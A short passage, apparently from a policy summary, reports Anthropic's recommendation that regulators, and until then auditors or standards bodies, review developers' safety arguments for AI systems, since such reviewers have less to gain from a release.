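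Anthropic recommends that third parties, probably through national regulation, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such regulation exists, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments. These reviewers would have to make the same uncertain inferences as the developer, but they would have less to gain from a release.
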